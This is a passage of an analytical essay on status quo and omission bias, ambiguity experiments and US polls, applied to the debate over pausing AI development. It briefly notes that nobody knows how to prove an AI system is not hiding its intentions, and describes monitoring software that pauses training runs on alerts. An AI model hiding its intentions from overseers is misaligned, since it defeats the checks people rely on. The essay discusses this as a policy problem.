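People can prefer the status quo for reasons other than bias. Switching can be expensive, and the outcome of a change is often harder to predict. Samuelson and Zeckhauser tried to exclude both reasons by writing questions in which switching cost nothing and every option came with the same amount of information. Their results suggest that loss aversion is only part of the cause of the bias, because the bias appeared in the budget and colour questions, which mentioned no gains or losses.

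Xiao and colleagues are less sure that the questions excluded switching costs. A person who changes the colour of a car on order only has to tell the dealer, and knows exactly what she will get. But someone deciding whether to change jobs may worry about having to move house, make new friends or do work she dislikes, even if the questionnaire mentions none of this. The bias was weakest in the question that left the least room for such worries, so some of what the other questions measured may be ordinary caution.

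People may also infer that an arrangement exists for a good reason. Samuelson and Zeckhauser noted that a student with almost no information about the safety budget could reasonably assume that somebody had chosen the current split carefully. Gilboa and Wang (2017), in *On Deciding When to Decide*, make a similar point about pension forms. If the form's designers make the most common choice the default, an employee who knows little about pensions may do well to accept it. But if everyone reasons this way, they can all copy a poor choice.

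How strong this inference is for AI depends on who chose the status quo and what it has survived. The present pace of progress results from competition among companies, each of which might prefer to slow down if the others did too, so no one chose it as the best pace. The inference is stronger for today's AI systems, which more than a billion people use without a catastrophe, but that record tells us much less about more capable systems. Switching costs are easier to defend as a reason to keep the status quo. A company that pauses leaves expensive computers idle and may lose its lead, and a government that ends a long pause risks a sudden jump in progress. Critics can check whether these costs are real, but a charge of bias does not answer them.

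### Omission bias

Omission bias concerns whether an outcome results from action or inaction, while status quo bias concerns whether things stay the same. The best-known example of omission bias is a 1990 experiment that Baron and Ritov (1994) describe in *Reference points and omission bias*. People imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could kill some children, and the experimenters asked for the highest vaccine death rate participants would accept. A parent who cares only about the child's survival should accept any rate below 10 in 10,000. Most people gave figures well below 9, and the average among these people was about 5. Some would accept no risk from the vaccine.

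Ritov and Baron's *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (2012), a reprint of the 1990 study, reports that missing information made people more reluctant to vaccinate. They were less willing when only children in a certain "risk group" could die from the vaccine, even though the overall death rate was the same and no test could show who was in the group.

Action and change usually go together, so Ritov and Baron separated them in *Status-quo and omission biases* (1992) by describing situations in which things would change unless somebody acted. People still preferred to do nothing, even though that meant a change. When both options required action, they showed no preference for the status quo. Much of the apparent preference for the status quo may therefore be reluctance to act. This probably doesn't explain all of it, because Schweitzer found a preference for the status quo even when keeping it required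 action, and Baron and Ritov found a separate status quo effect in later experiments.

Modern replications support omission bias more clearly for moral judgments than for decisions. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, gave 313 Americans a story from the original research about a tennis player who wants his opponent to eat a salad dressing that will make him ill. Each person read one of two versions, in which the player either recommends the dressing or says nothing when the opponent orders it himself. People judged the player who spoke up more immoral and more responsible, by about half a standard deviation. But they expected more regret after inaction than after action, which counts against the common explanation that people avoid acting for fear of regret.

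*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) combined 21 samples and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was weaker for decisions than for blame, and there was some sign that journals had published positive results more readily. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, question whether the vaccine studies show a bias at all. Jamison and colleagues report critics' objections that a choice about a child's life involves fixed moral beliefs, and that asking for the highest tolerable death rate is a confusing way to find out whether somebody would vaccinate. Jiménez and Mesoudi (2020) found no omission bias in how people perceive and remember information about vaccines.

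Omission bias can favour either pausing or continuing, depending on which option looks like the act. In the running example, with a 25% chance of catastrophe, continuing falls short of a good AI future by 25 points on average, and pausing falls short by a certain 30. Suppose a person counts harm from acting twice as heavily as harm from not acting, roughly as the reluctant parents did. If she sees building a new model as the act, she counts a loss of 50 for continuing and 30 for pausing, so she pauses. If she sees a ban as the act, she counts 25 for continuing and 60 for pausing, so she continues. An engineer deciding whether to build and a legislator deciding whether to ban could therefore share this bias and reach opposite conclusions.

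### Bewley's rule

The economist Truman Bewley described a rule by which someone may keep to the status quo without any of these biases. Savage's theory assumes that a person can compare any two options and either prefer one or be indifferent between them. Bewley, in *Knightian Decision Theory*, dropped this assumption. His decision-maker considers a set *C* of probabilities possible, and prefers option *f* to option *g* only if

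EU(*f*, *P*) > EU(*g*, *P*) for every *P* in *C*

If each option does better under some of the probabilities, she has no preference between them. Bewley then assumed inertia, which means she leaves the status quo only for an option she prefers to it.

In the running example, continuing is worth between 55 and 95 and a pause is worth 70. Neither option is better over the whole range from 5% to 45%, so she keeps whichever option is already in place. A narrower range can give her a reason to switch.

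| Probabilities of catastrophe she considers possible | If development is under way | If a pause is in force |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 45% | She continues | She keeps the pause |
| 5% to 25% | She continues | She ends the pause |
| 35% to 45% | She starts a pause | She keeps the pause |

A person who follows maxmin, by contrast, chooses the pause in the first row whichever option is in place. Once a pause is in force, though, a person following either rule would end it when the highest probability of catastrophe falls below 30%. If safety research removed a tenth of the remaining danger every year, that probability would fall from 45% to 29.5% in four years, and either person would then resume development.

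Even a good compromise can fail Bewley's test. The slower pace described earlier, which loses 5 points to delay, beats both pausing and continuing at the midpoint. Suppose it reduces every probability of catastrophe by two-fifths. If the probability at full speed is only 5%, the slower pace is worth 92.15 and full speed is worth 95, so someone already at full speed will not slow down. If the delay lost only 1 point, the slower pace would beat full speed and the pause at every probability in the range. Bewley's rule therefore supports precautions with small losses from either starting point, but supports those with large losses only for someone who has already adopted them.

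Inertia is a separate assumption from the lack of a preference, and Bewley argues in the version of his paper published in 2002 that it is rational. One argument for it is that a person who switches freely between options she cannot compare can end up certainly worse off. She might exchange continued development for the pause, and then the pause for a badly run version of continued development that is worth 2 points less however great the danger turns out to be. Inertia prevents this loss by keeping her from making the first exchange.

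But to apply Bewley's rule, someone must decide what the status quo is. A person who treats today's AI capabilities as the status quo will choose a pause, and one who treats today's rate of progress as the status quo will choose to continue, even if they agree about every value and probability. The rule gives neither a reason to adopt the other's starting point. Laboratory experiments have tested whether people follow the rule.

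### When voters do not know who will gain

Majority voting can preserve the status quo even when voters know all the odds and have no attachment to the status quo. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, showed that this can happen when people cannot tell in advance which of them will gain from a change. For example, a reform might make 51 of 100 voters $5 richer and the other 49 $1 poorer, a total gain of $206. If everyone knew who would gain, the reform would pass by 51 votes to 49.

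Now suppose that 49 of the winners know they will gain. The remaining 51 voters know only that two of them will gain and 49 will lose. Each of them has an expected payoff of (2 × 5 − 49 × 1)/51, or about −$0.76, and votes against, so the reform fails by 51 votes to 49. If the government had imposed it anyway, all 51 winners would have found out that they gained and would have voted to keep it. Voters can also pass a reform by mistake, but they can repeal it once they see who has lost. They are less likely to correct a mistaken rejection, because voters who were unsure never learn whether they would have gained.

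Uncertainty about who will gain and who will lose favours whichever AI policy is already in force. If a pause needs a majority, people whose jobs it would save may vote against it because they don't know their jobs are in danger. If the release of new models needs a majority, people whom those models would cure may vote against it because they are not ill yet. But the argument applies only to effects that differ between people, such as those on jobs and incomes, and not to a catastrophe that killed everyone, since there would be no uncertainty about who would lose.

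The example also assumes that voters care only about their average gain. In a 2004 comment published under the same title, Antonio Ciccone gave another reason why a reform may last. Once it is in force, people move into work that benefits from it and then vote to keep it. Some of them would have rejected it beforehand even if they had known exactly how it would affect them. Workers who retrain to use AI would have a similar reason to oppose a later pause. A long pause could also create supporters among people who had built careers in work that AI would otherwise do.

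### What happens if nobody acts

Attachment to the status quo and reluctance to act have different effects on AI policy depending on who is deciding.

| Decision-maker | If they do nothing | What takes an act |
|---|---|---|
| A company in the middle of a training run | Training continues | Pausing |
| A legislature with no law on AI | Development continues | Pausing |
| A regulator that must approve each new model | New models stay off the market | Releasing a model |
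| A state that has joined a treaty to halt development | Its obligation to halt continues | Withdrawing |
| A government whose moratorium has an expiry date | The pause ends | Extending it |
| A government whose moratorium has no expiry date | The pause continues | Ending it |

A company in the middle of a training run has also already spent money on it, which should not affect the decision but often does. Samuelson and Zeckhauser cite an official investigation into the failure of the Teton Dam, which found that the US Bureau of Reclamation had never halted a dam after construction began, even when it discovered safety flaws. They also mention the aircraft maker Lockheed, which kept building an unprofitable airliner in the hope of recovering its investment. Lockheed's shares rose 18% the day after it announced it would stop.

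A company can change its own default by making rules in advance. OpenAI adopted such a rule in August 2026, after the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Monitoring software must alert safety staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and staff must pause the run immediately if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Training still continues by default if the software detects nothing, but an alert makes pausing the default. Companies differ on how readily they should stop. Days earlier, Anthropic had argued that it did not need to pause as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

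Legislators may feel less responsible for harm they fail to prevent by passing no AI law than for benefits they would destroy by passing a ban. Under a licensing system, the same bias can favor delay, because the regulator acts by approving a model. If that model causes a disaster, people can blame her for approving it, but they rarely blame an official for deaths that occur because a useful model came late. Licensing can therefore slow development more than lawmakers intended. It also protects the public when a company knows more about the danger than the regulator does, because the company has to supply the evidence.

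Before a treaty exists, each state continues AI development unless it acts, and it may not want to act unless the others do. OpenAI says it will support compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". After states have signed, inertia favours the treaty on paper, since a government must announce that it is leaving. But to enforce the treaty, inspectors have to keep visiting data centres and officials have to keep tracking chips. If they stop, companies or governments can resume development in secret.

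### Whether pauses become permanent

Opponents of a pause often say that once it starts, it will never end. Matthew Barnett made this case during the 2023 debate in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would adopt legal restrictions with no predictable end date that held back advanced AI for more than ten years. He acknowledges that some past moratoriums ended soon and others lasted. Scientists or officials soon lifted the voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, and the 2014 moratorium on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. But the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground became a treaty in 1963, and many countries still ban human cloning and the editing of genes that children would inherit.

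Barnett's main example of a short pause that grew is German nuclear power. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, the German government announced a three-month moratorium, which became part of a plan to close all the country's nuclear plants. The example shows that a temporary halt can come before a permanent one, but inertia does not explain it well. A three-month moratorium ends if nobody acts, and the German parliament had to pass a law that summer to close the plants. Nuclear power had also faced strong opposition in Germany for decades. An expiry date keeps a pause from continuing through inaction, but it does not stop a majority from voting to extend it.

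Barnett has a better argument that is specific to AI. If a pause ends only when companies prove that their systems are safe, it could last for decades, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is not hiding its intentions. Compute overhang would make the pause even harder to end, because a longer pause would lead to a larger jump in capability afterward and so give governments more reason to extend it. Neither mechanism requires bias. Under Bewley's rule, a careful person would also keep a pause for as long as she still considers a probability of catastrophe above 30% possible. The conditions for ending a pause therefore matter more than its planned end date.

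Like Alexander, Barnett expects cheaper chips to undermine a long ban. The price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years, so he expects about a decade of progress to cancel out even an elevenfold increase in hardware prices caused by an international ban. He concludes that a ban lasting more than a few decades would probably need a global police state. His two worries are compatible, because a pause could last long enough to do serious harm and still fail in the end. But if he is right, inertia alone would not keep AI paused for good.

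A pause at OpenAI in August 2026 is a small test of the claim. The company stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported that its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Many other jobs would also stay paused until the company had moved them to more secure systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

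The two-week pause shows only that an AI pause can end, and Barnett does not claim that every pause becomes permanent. It took place at one company, and the people who started it could end it without asking a legislature or a rival. They used the time to secure their research environments, a job that engineers could finish, and they had strong commercial reasons to resume work.

A government moratorium would differ from OpenAI's pause on all these points. Its supporters might include people who never wanted AI, and officials would take the blame for restarting it. The 1974 halt to DNA research is a somewhat closer comparison because a whole field stopped and then resumed, but it was voluntary too. So we can't learn much from either case about how long a compulsory pause would last.

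## Experiments that combine ambiguity with a status quo

Ambiguity aversion and status quo bias can push the same person in opposite directions. Suppose someone thinks a pause is safe but the odds of the possible outcomes of continued development are unknown. Her dislike of ambiguity would give her a reason to pause, and any attachment to what is already happening would give her a reason to continue. In a few laboratory experiments, researchers gave people bets with unknown odds and then offered to swap them for bets with known odds.

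### Keeping a bet with unknown odds

Roca, Hogarth and Maule (2006), in *Ambiguity seeking as a result of the status quo bias*, ran three experiments with students at Leeds University Business School. In the first, which used Ellsberg's two urns, 180 students imagined winning £10 if they guessed the colour of a ball correctly. Some chose an urn. Others received a ticket to play the unknown urn, and could keep it or exchange it for one to play the known urn. The rest also received a ticket for the unknown urn, but picked their colour before they heard about the exchange.

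| Group | Students | Played the unknown urn |
|---|---|---|
| Chose an urn freely | 72 | 28 (39%) |
| Received a ticket for the unknown urn | 41 | 24 (59%) |
| Received the ticket and picked a colour before the offer | 67 | 50 (75%) |

Most students avoided the unknown urn when they chose freely, as Ellsberg would have expected, but most kept a ticket for it once they had one. Roca and colleagues suspect that regret is part of the reason. People expect to feel worse about giving away a winning ticket than about failing to swap for one, and picking a colour makes it easier to imagine the ticket winning. The experimenters also drew a ball from each urn in front of everyone, so students who exchanged their tickets would find out whether they had given up a winning one.

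Each group attended its own session, so differences between the sessions could have caused part of the effect. The students also couldn't say that they didn't care which urn they played, and a student who doesn't care may as well keep the ticket she has.

The other two experiments used real money. In one, 78 students bet on urns of 90 balls, 30 of them red. The other 60 were split evenly between blue and yellow in the known urn, and in unknown proportions in the unknown urn. A typical bet paid 4,000 points for red, 1,500 for blue and 500 for yellow, with 2,000 points worth £5. Ten randomly chosen students received their winnings. In the other experiment, 86 students faced the same bets described as investments, with prizes that depended on whether a share price rose, fell or stayed the same. For the known investment, students learned that each outcome had occurred on 30 of the last 90 days.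 For the ambiguous one, they learned only that the price had stayed the same on 30 days.

Some students chose freely, some received tickets for the ambiguous bets from the experimenter, and some picked their favourite ambiguous bet and were then offered its known counterpart. The table shows how often each group played the ambiguous bet in the first half of the session.

| Group | Urns | Stock market |
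|---|---|---|
| Chose freely | 43% | 35% |
| Received the ambiguous bets | 52% | 47% |
| Picked an ambiguous bet themselves | 71% | 59% |

All the differences go in the same direction, but only the students who had picked their own bet differed reliably from those who chose freely. The groups that simply received tickets had just 16 and 17 students, so a modest effect could easily have gone undetected.

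In the second half of each session, the same students faced the choices in another form. Most decisions stayed the same. Between 17% and 36% changed, depending on the group, and about three-quarters or more of those changes were towards the ambiguous bet when the student owned it. Roca and colleagues think the effect was weaker in this half because students recognised the question and wanted to be consistent. If so, people who have heard a policy described both as the status quo and as a fresh choice may be less biased than those who have heard only one description.

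### Known and unknown odds on each side

Roca and colleagues always gave people the ambiguous bet to own, so they did not test whether people also prefer to keep a bet with known odds. Maltz and Romagnoli (2015), in *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias*, tested every combination of ambiguous and known-odds bets with 143 students at New York University. One bag held 50 white and 50 black chips. The ambiguous bag held 100 chips, and the two decimal digits of the Dow Jones share index at the end of the session set how many were white, so students had no reason to suspect the experimenters of rigging it.

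Students first compared a bet that paid $10 for white and $4 for black with 15 alternatives, such as one that paid $9 and $6 or one that paid $14 and $2. Later they received a card saying that they owned the $10 and $4 bet, and decided whether to swap it for each of the same 15 alternatives. There were four groups, one for each combination of a known or unknown bag for the $10 and $4 bet and a known or unknown bag for the alternatives. The two bags were always separate. The table shows how much more often students chose the $10 and $4 bet once they owned it, adjusted for the prizes in the alternatives.

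| Bet the student owned | Alternatives | Increase in choosing the owned bet |
|---|---|---|
| Known odds | Known odds | 4 percentage points, not reliable |
| Known odds | Unknown odds | 12 percentage points |
| Unknown odds | Known odds | 10 percentage points |
| Unknown odds | Unknown odds | 1 percentage point, not reliable |

A 10-point increase means that a student kept her own bet in 1.5 more of the 15 choices. The alternatives came in two lists, and each bet in a list was worth 50 cents more on average than the one before it. She therefore kept her bet for about three-quarters of a step longer in each list, or 38 cents. This means she needed a premium of about 5% of the average payoff to give up an unknown bet for a known one. Students who owned the known bet needed a premium of about 6%.

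The evidence that matched options produce no bias is weaker than it looks in the table, because each group had only 31 to 43 students. By a rough calculation from the averages and significance levels that Maltz and Romagnoli report, chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two mixed groups and the two matched groups about 4% of the time. Neither mixed group differed clearly from either matched group.

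### Why the usual explanations do not fit

If loss aversion caused the bias, students should have favored their own bet in all four groups, because a student who swaps could always find that her old bet would have paid more. Maltz and Romagnoli give an example with two known bags, using a loss weight of 3.4 from an earlier experiment. Before she owns a bet, a student compares each prize with $7, a typical average payoff, and prefers a bet that pays $7 and $6 to one that pays $10 and $4. Once she owns the $10 and $4 bet, she compares the new prizes with what her own bet might have paid, and refuses to swap.

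This rules out strong loss aversion more clearly than weak loss aversion. Under the same formulas, the student changes her mind about this pair of bets only if her loss weight is above 2, and several of the estimates described earlier are lower. But no degree of loss aversion explains why the bias was larger when exactly one bag was unknown.

Bewley's rule, under which a person leaves the status quo only for something better at every probability she considers possible, does better. It correctly implies no bias between two known bags and some bias when one bag is unknown. However, it also implies a bias when both are unknown. Suppose a student thinks an unknown bag contains between 40 and 60 white chips, and she can swap her $10 and $4 bet for one on an unknown bag that pays $15 and $2. The new bet is worth between $7.20 and $9.80 on average. If her own bet is on the known bag, it is worth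 exactly $7, so she swaps. If it is on another unknown bag, it could be worth as much as $7.60, so the new bet might be worse and she keeps her own.

Maltz and Romagnoli prove a more general version of this for the model in Ortoleva's *Status quo bias, multiple priors and uncertainty aversion*, which builds on the same idea. If a person's range of probabilities is symmetric and she is biased towards a known bet over an unknown one, she must also be biased between two unknown ones. But the students with two unknown bags showed almost no bias.

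Maltz and Romagnoli suggest that people keep what they have when the alternative is a different kind of thing, because different kinds of things are hard to compare. They point out that people show no bias when exchanging one sum of money for another, but usually ask more to sell a lottery ticket than they would pay to buy it. They left a direct test to later work. A later version of their paper, *Status Quo Bias under Uncertainty*, reports the same four results and gives the same explanation.

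### Results that disagree

Other researchers have found status quo bias where Maltz and Romagnoli found almost none. Sautua (2016), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Diversification*, ran an experiment with 100 people, nearly all students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Some picked one of two dice with a known 50% chance of winning $10. Others picked one of two bags of red and blue balls, whose mix an assistant had drawn at random and kept secret. Sautua then offered everyone 10 cents to switch to the other die or bag, which was otherwise no better or worse. Among those with dice, 47% refused, compared with 61% of those with bags. In an earlier experiment, in which Sautua assigned the die or bag instead of letting people pick, 31% of those with dice and 49% of those with bags refused.

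Bewley's rule can explain why more people refused when the odds were unknown, but not why so many refused when the odds were known. The findings may be compatible. Ten cents is 2% of the average payoff of $5, while Maltz and Romagnoli's alternatives differed by 50 cents. A weak attachment to the status quo could stop many people from switching for 10 cents but rarely show up when the alternatives differ by 50 cents. If so, the bias between two equally unknown options is small but not zero.

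Status quo bias can also appear when the odds of both options are known. In *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect* (Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou, 2020), 211 people at the University of St Andrews each made one choice between lotteries. Two of the lotteries had the same average payoff, but one was riskier and had a larger top prize. Some people also saw a third, clearly inferior lottery. Among them, 45% of those who owned no lottery took the riskier one, while 61% of those who already owned it kept it. This difference of 16 percentage points is on the edge of statistical significance. When people chose between only the first two lotteries, 34% took the riskier one, but comparing the 61% with this group would also include any effect of the third lottery.

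Dissimilarity might explain this result too, since a safe lottery and a risky one differ in a way. But if any difference between two options can count as dissimilarity, the idea can be made to fit any result after the fact. To make predictions, it needs a rule for deciding in advance which options are alike.

Results from small urn experiments have failed to replicate before. Pulford and Gill (2014), in *Good luck, bad luck, and ambiguity aversion*, first found that people made to feel lucky became much more willing to bet on unknown odds, but the effect did not appear in five larger follow-up experiments. Separate teams in England and in New York found that people often keep a bet with unknown odds when offered one with known odds, which makes this the most dependable result here. The size of this effect, and what happens when both options are alike, are much less certain.

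### What this would mean for AI

A status quo bias favours a pause only if a pause is already in place. How strong the bias is seems to depend on whether people think they know the odds of one option better than those of the other. The table applies Maltz and Romagnoli's results to each combination of these two conditions.

| How the odds look | If continued development is the status quo | If a pause is the status quo |
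|---|---|---|
| Known for both | Little bias | Little bias |
| Unknown for continuing, known for pausing | Bias towards continuing, about 10 points, against ambiguity aversion | Bias towards pausing, about 12 points, added to ambiguity aversion |
| Known for continuing, unknown for pausing | Bias towards continuing, about 12 points, added to ambiguity aversion | Bias towards pausing, about 10 points, against ambiguity aversion |
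| Unknown for both | Little bias | Little bias |

The original running example belongs in the second row, because the pause is worth a sure 70 and the odds of continuing are unknown. A person in that row who dislikes ambiguity might choose the pause from a neutral list but vote to continue development already under way, just as most of the Leeds students kept the unknown urn. If a pause were in force, ambiguity aversion and status quo bias would both favour keeping it. People who see AI progress as familiar and a worldwide halt as untried belong in the third row, where both attitudes favour continuing as long as development is under way.

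The last row probably describes most well-informed people, since they have good reason to see the odds as unknown on both sides. Whether a pause works depends partly on whether rivals honour it, and people seem to treat such questions as ambiguous. In a pilot experiment in *Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets* (2019), people played a prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player gains by betraying the other, and found the other player's choice almost as ambiguous as an Ellsberg urn. A person who starts out thinking a pause is safe may therefore move from the second row to the last as she thinks about China or a careless company. Maltz and Romagnoli's results suggest she would then show little status quo bias, though Sautua's suggest a small one would remain.

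In the running example, continuing is worth 75 at the midpoint probability of catastrophe and pausing is worth 70. Suppose a pause is already in force, and status quo bias leads its supporters to want a 6% premium before they give it up. Continuing would have to be worth 70 × 1.06 = 74.2, so they would still resume development. If the probability of catastrophe were higher, continuing would be worth less, and the same premium could lead them to keep the pause.

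| Status quo | Premium | Probability of catastrophe at which she changes course |
|---|---|---|
| A pause | 6% | She resumes development below 25.8% |
| Neither | None | The options tie at 30% |
| Continued development | 5% | She starts a pause above 33.3% |

If she puts the danger between 25.8% and 33.3%, she keeps whatever is in place. Outside that range, the status quo doesn't affect her choice. Experts' estimates of the danger vary far more widely than that, so a bias of this size would rarely explain why two people in the debate disagree.

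It could still matter in combination with ambiguity aversion. The person described earlier, who follows the smooth model with a square root for her attitude to ambiguity, values continuing at 73.6. She would choose it over a pause worth 70 if neither were in place, but she would not give up an existing pause for it, because she would need at least 74.2 to switch. Neither ambiguity aversion nor status quo bias would keep her in the pause by itself. The margin is very thin, though, and a premium of 5% would not be enough.

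### From small bets to an AI pause

A premium measured in cents may not hold when civilisation is at stake. If the 6% reflects a feeling that a few cents are not worth the trouble of switching, it should shrink to almost nothing when the stakes are large. If people favour their present situation by a fixed proportion, it should stay at 6%. It could also grow, since the students had owned their bets for minutes, while companies and governments have built plans around AI progress for years. The experiments do not show which of these would happen.

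The students in these experiments could only win money. People tend to treat unknown odds differently when they face losses, and many see a possible AI catastrophe as a loss. *Representing Attitudes Towards Ambiguity in Hilbert Space* (2019) reports an experiment in which people chose between a known 60% chance of a loss and an unknown chance between 40% and 80%. In that experiment 59% chose the unknown chance, and in a similar one 65% did. People who see their prospects as losses may therefore prefer ambiguity, and for them the effect of ambiguity aversion in the second and third rows of the table would need to be reversed. None of the experiments described here tested people who already owned a bet that could only lose.

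A student's bag of chips also stays the same whatever she does, whereas a supporter of a pause or of continued development can reasonably favour that option because she expects to improve its odds. In the laboratory, the status quo was obviously the ticket or card in the student's hand. In AI policy, "status quo" has several senses, and someone who is unsure which one applies may not feel attached to any of them.

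People seem to hold on more firmly to an option they chose themselves. In the Leeds experiments, students were more likely to keep a bet they had picked, and Sautua found much the same with dice and bags. A minister who had campaigned for a moratorium might therefore be slower to end it than a successor who inherited it, and a chief executive who had launched a training programme might be slower to stop it. This is a guess from bets worth a few pounds, but historians could check it against past moratoriums.

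Sautua's participants also often kept to their choices when new evidence arrived. They said in advance what they would do if a practice draw from one bag won and a practice draw from the other lost, and 76% would have kept their earlier choice whichever bag won. When the choice was between dice, and the known odds moved to 60% on one and 40% on the other, only 35% kept their choice whichever die had the better odds. A winning draw should have raised a careful person's estimate for that bag to at least 60%, so the strength of the evidence can hardly justify the difference. If decision-makers behave the same way, a pause meant to end when research shows that AI is safe could continue after the research has shown it, and development could continue despite warning signs.

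Regret may influence policy less than it influenced choices in the laboratory, because the Leeds students would see both balls drawn, but no one sees the result of a rejected policy. Officials can still expect blame, which may matter more to them than private regret.

The experiments exclude, by design, one reason for caution, which is the value of keeping options open. A student who makes a mistaken bet loses very little and can choose differently next time. But a catastrophe would end all later choices, and a country that loses its lead in AI may never recover it. It can therefore make sense to stay with an option that keeps others open, which an observer could easily mistake for status quo bias. A short pause may be such an option if companies can restart their work, and so may careful development if they can still stop.

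The decision about AI is also collective. A student in an experiment risks only her own winnings and doesn't have to persuade anyone, but a legislature must find a majority, which is harder when members don't know who would gain from a change. A group may argue its members out of a bias they would each show alone, or it may reinforce that bias. Maltz and Romagnoli note that professional traders are less prone to status quo bias than other people, so experience may help, but no one has experience deciding whether to pause AI worldwide.

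## What surveys and votes show about support for slowing AI

The wording of a survey question sets the status quo, much as an experimenter does by choosing which bet a person starts out owning. Nearly every question about slowing AI presents development as already happening and a pause as the change, so status quo bias should reduce support for a pause. Most Americans surveyed support one anyway, though the size of the majority depends on the wording.

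### Whether AI is moving too fast

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Another 27% thought the pace "about right" and 8% thought it too slow, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

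Other pollsters found in 2026 that between 50% and 71% of respondents thought AI was advancing too fast. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63% in February. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports 71% in a May YouGov poll for The Economist. Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) reports that half of 1,502 registered voters held this view in a September poll for a new group led by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had opposed when he ran for Congress.

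Some of this variation probably comes from how pollsters handle people with no opinion. Pew recorded 16% as not sure, 19% as content with the pace and 2% as wanting it faster. AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, so almost everyone chose one. The "too fast" share is nearly the same in both polls, but more people chose "about right" or "too slow" in the AP-NORC poll. This may mean that people without a firm view are less worried than others, although the two polls were seven months apart and used different samples.

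All these questions use today's pace as the baseline without telling people what that pace is, and none covers what anyone should do about it. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose a pause because she expects China to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, on a poll from September 2026, concluded that the public wants to slow development but not stop it.

### Support for a pause

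In the summer of 2025, the polling company Verasight told 1,509 American adults that "some experts have proposed a temporary pause" on AI systems able to beat people at most tasks, to last "until stronger regulations are in place", and asked, "Do you support or oppose this idea?" Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that about 67% were in favour, 16% were against and 17% were not sure. The question mentioned experts who supported a pause but none who opposed it, and it mentioned no drawbacks.

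A few weeks later the communications firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. People rated each approach separately, and the percentages imply that more than a third supported both. Those people may have wanted a pause first and careful development afterwards, but the survey does not show that people who supported a pause preferred it to a slowdown.

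The most recent of these polls followed a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, describes two main measures, a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a temporary pause on other advanced AI until a federal regulator has set safety rules. Data for Progress, a polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal in September 2026. The news site Common Dreams reported that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats and 63% among Republicans. Because the question combined the two measures, respondents who wanted a pause but no permanent ban had to accept or reject both.

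Support was almost the same as in the Verasight poll, but opposition was 9 points higher and fewer people were undecided. As with the questions about pace, the undecided may lean against slowing down. The polls also differ in their samples and proposals, and a year of news came between them.

| Survey | Proposal | When the halt ends | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, mid-2025 | Pause on systems that beat people at most tasks | When stronger regulations exist | 67% |
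| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Immediate pause on advanced AI | When developers prove safety | Just under two-thirds |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Pause on advanced AI, with a ban on superintelligence | When a regulator has set rules; the ban is permanent | 68% |

Support is nearly the same for each of these proposals, though they could have very different results. A regulator might write rules in a year or two, but a pause that ends only with proof of safety could last for decades, as Barnett warned.

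The Sentience Institute's 2023 AIMS survey shows the same pattern within one set of questions. In the survey, 71% of respondents supported government regulation to slow AI, 69% a six-month pause, 64% a worldwide ban on data centres big enough to train AI smarter than people, and 63% a ban on smarter-than-human general AI. Support for the bans was only 7 or 8 points lower than support for regulation to slow AI. People who had weighed the drawbacks of each policy would probably have distinguished more sharply between them, so the answers look more like a general wish for caution than a judgment on each policy.

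It is not always obvious which sense of "status quo" these questions evoke. Bryson Gillette told respondents that several companies "are actively working to develop Expert-level AI", which makes development the status quo. Verasight's question also implied that development was under way, but the systems it proposed to pause did not yet exist in 2025, so a pause could also look like keeping things as they were.

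Nobody has built superintelligence yet, so survey questions can present it as something new to oppose rather than an activity to halt. In September 2026, Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Opposing something new and halting something already under way can amount to the same policy, but a survey that asks about only one can't show how much the difference affects support.

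### How much the wording changes the answers

In spring 2023 YouGov tried three wordings of a question about pausing some kinds of AI research. Support ranged from 58% to 61% and opposition from 19% to 23%. The think tank Rethink Priorities then put a similar question to 2,444 adults, and from their answers Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, estimated that 51% of Americans would support a pause, 25% would oppose it, 20% were neutral and 4% did not know.

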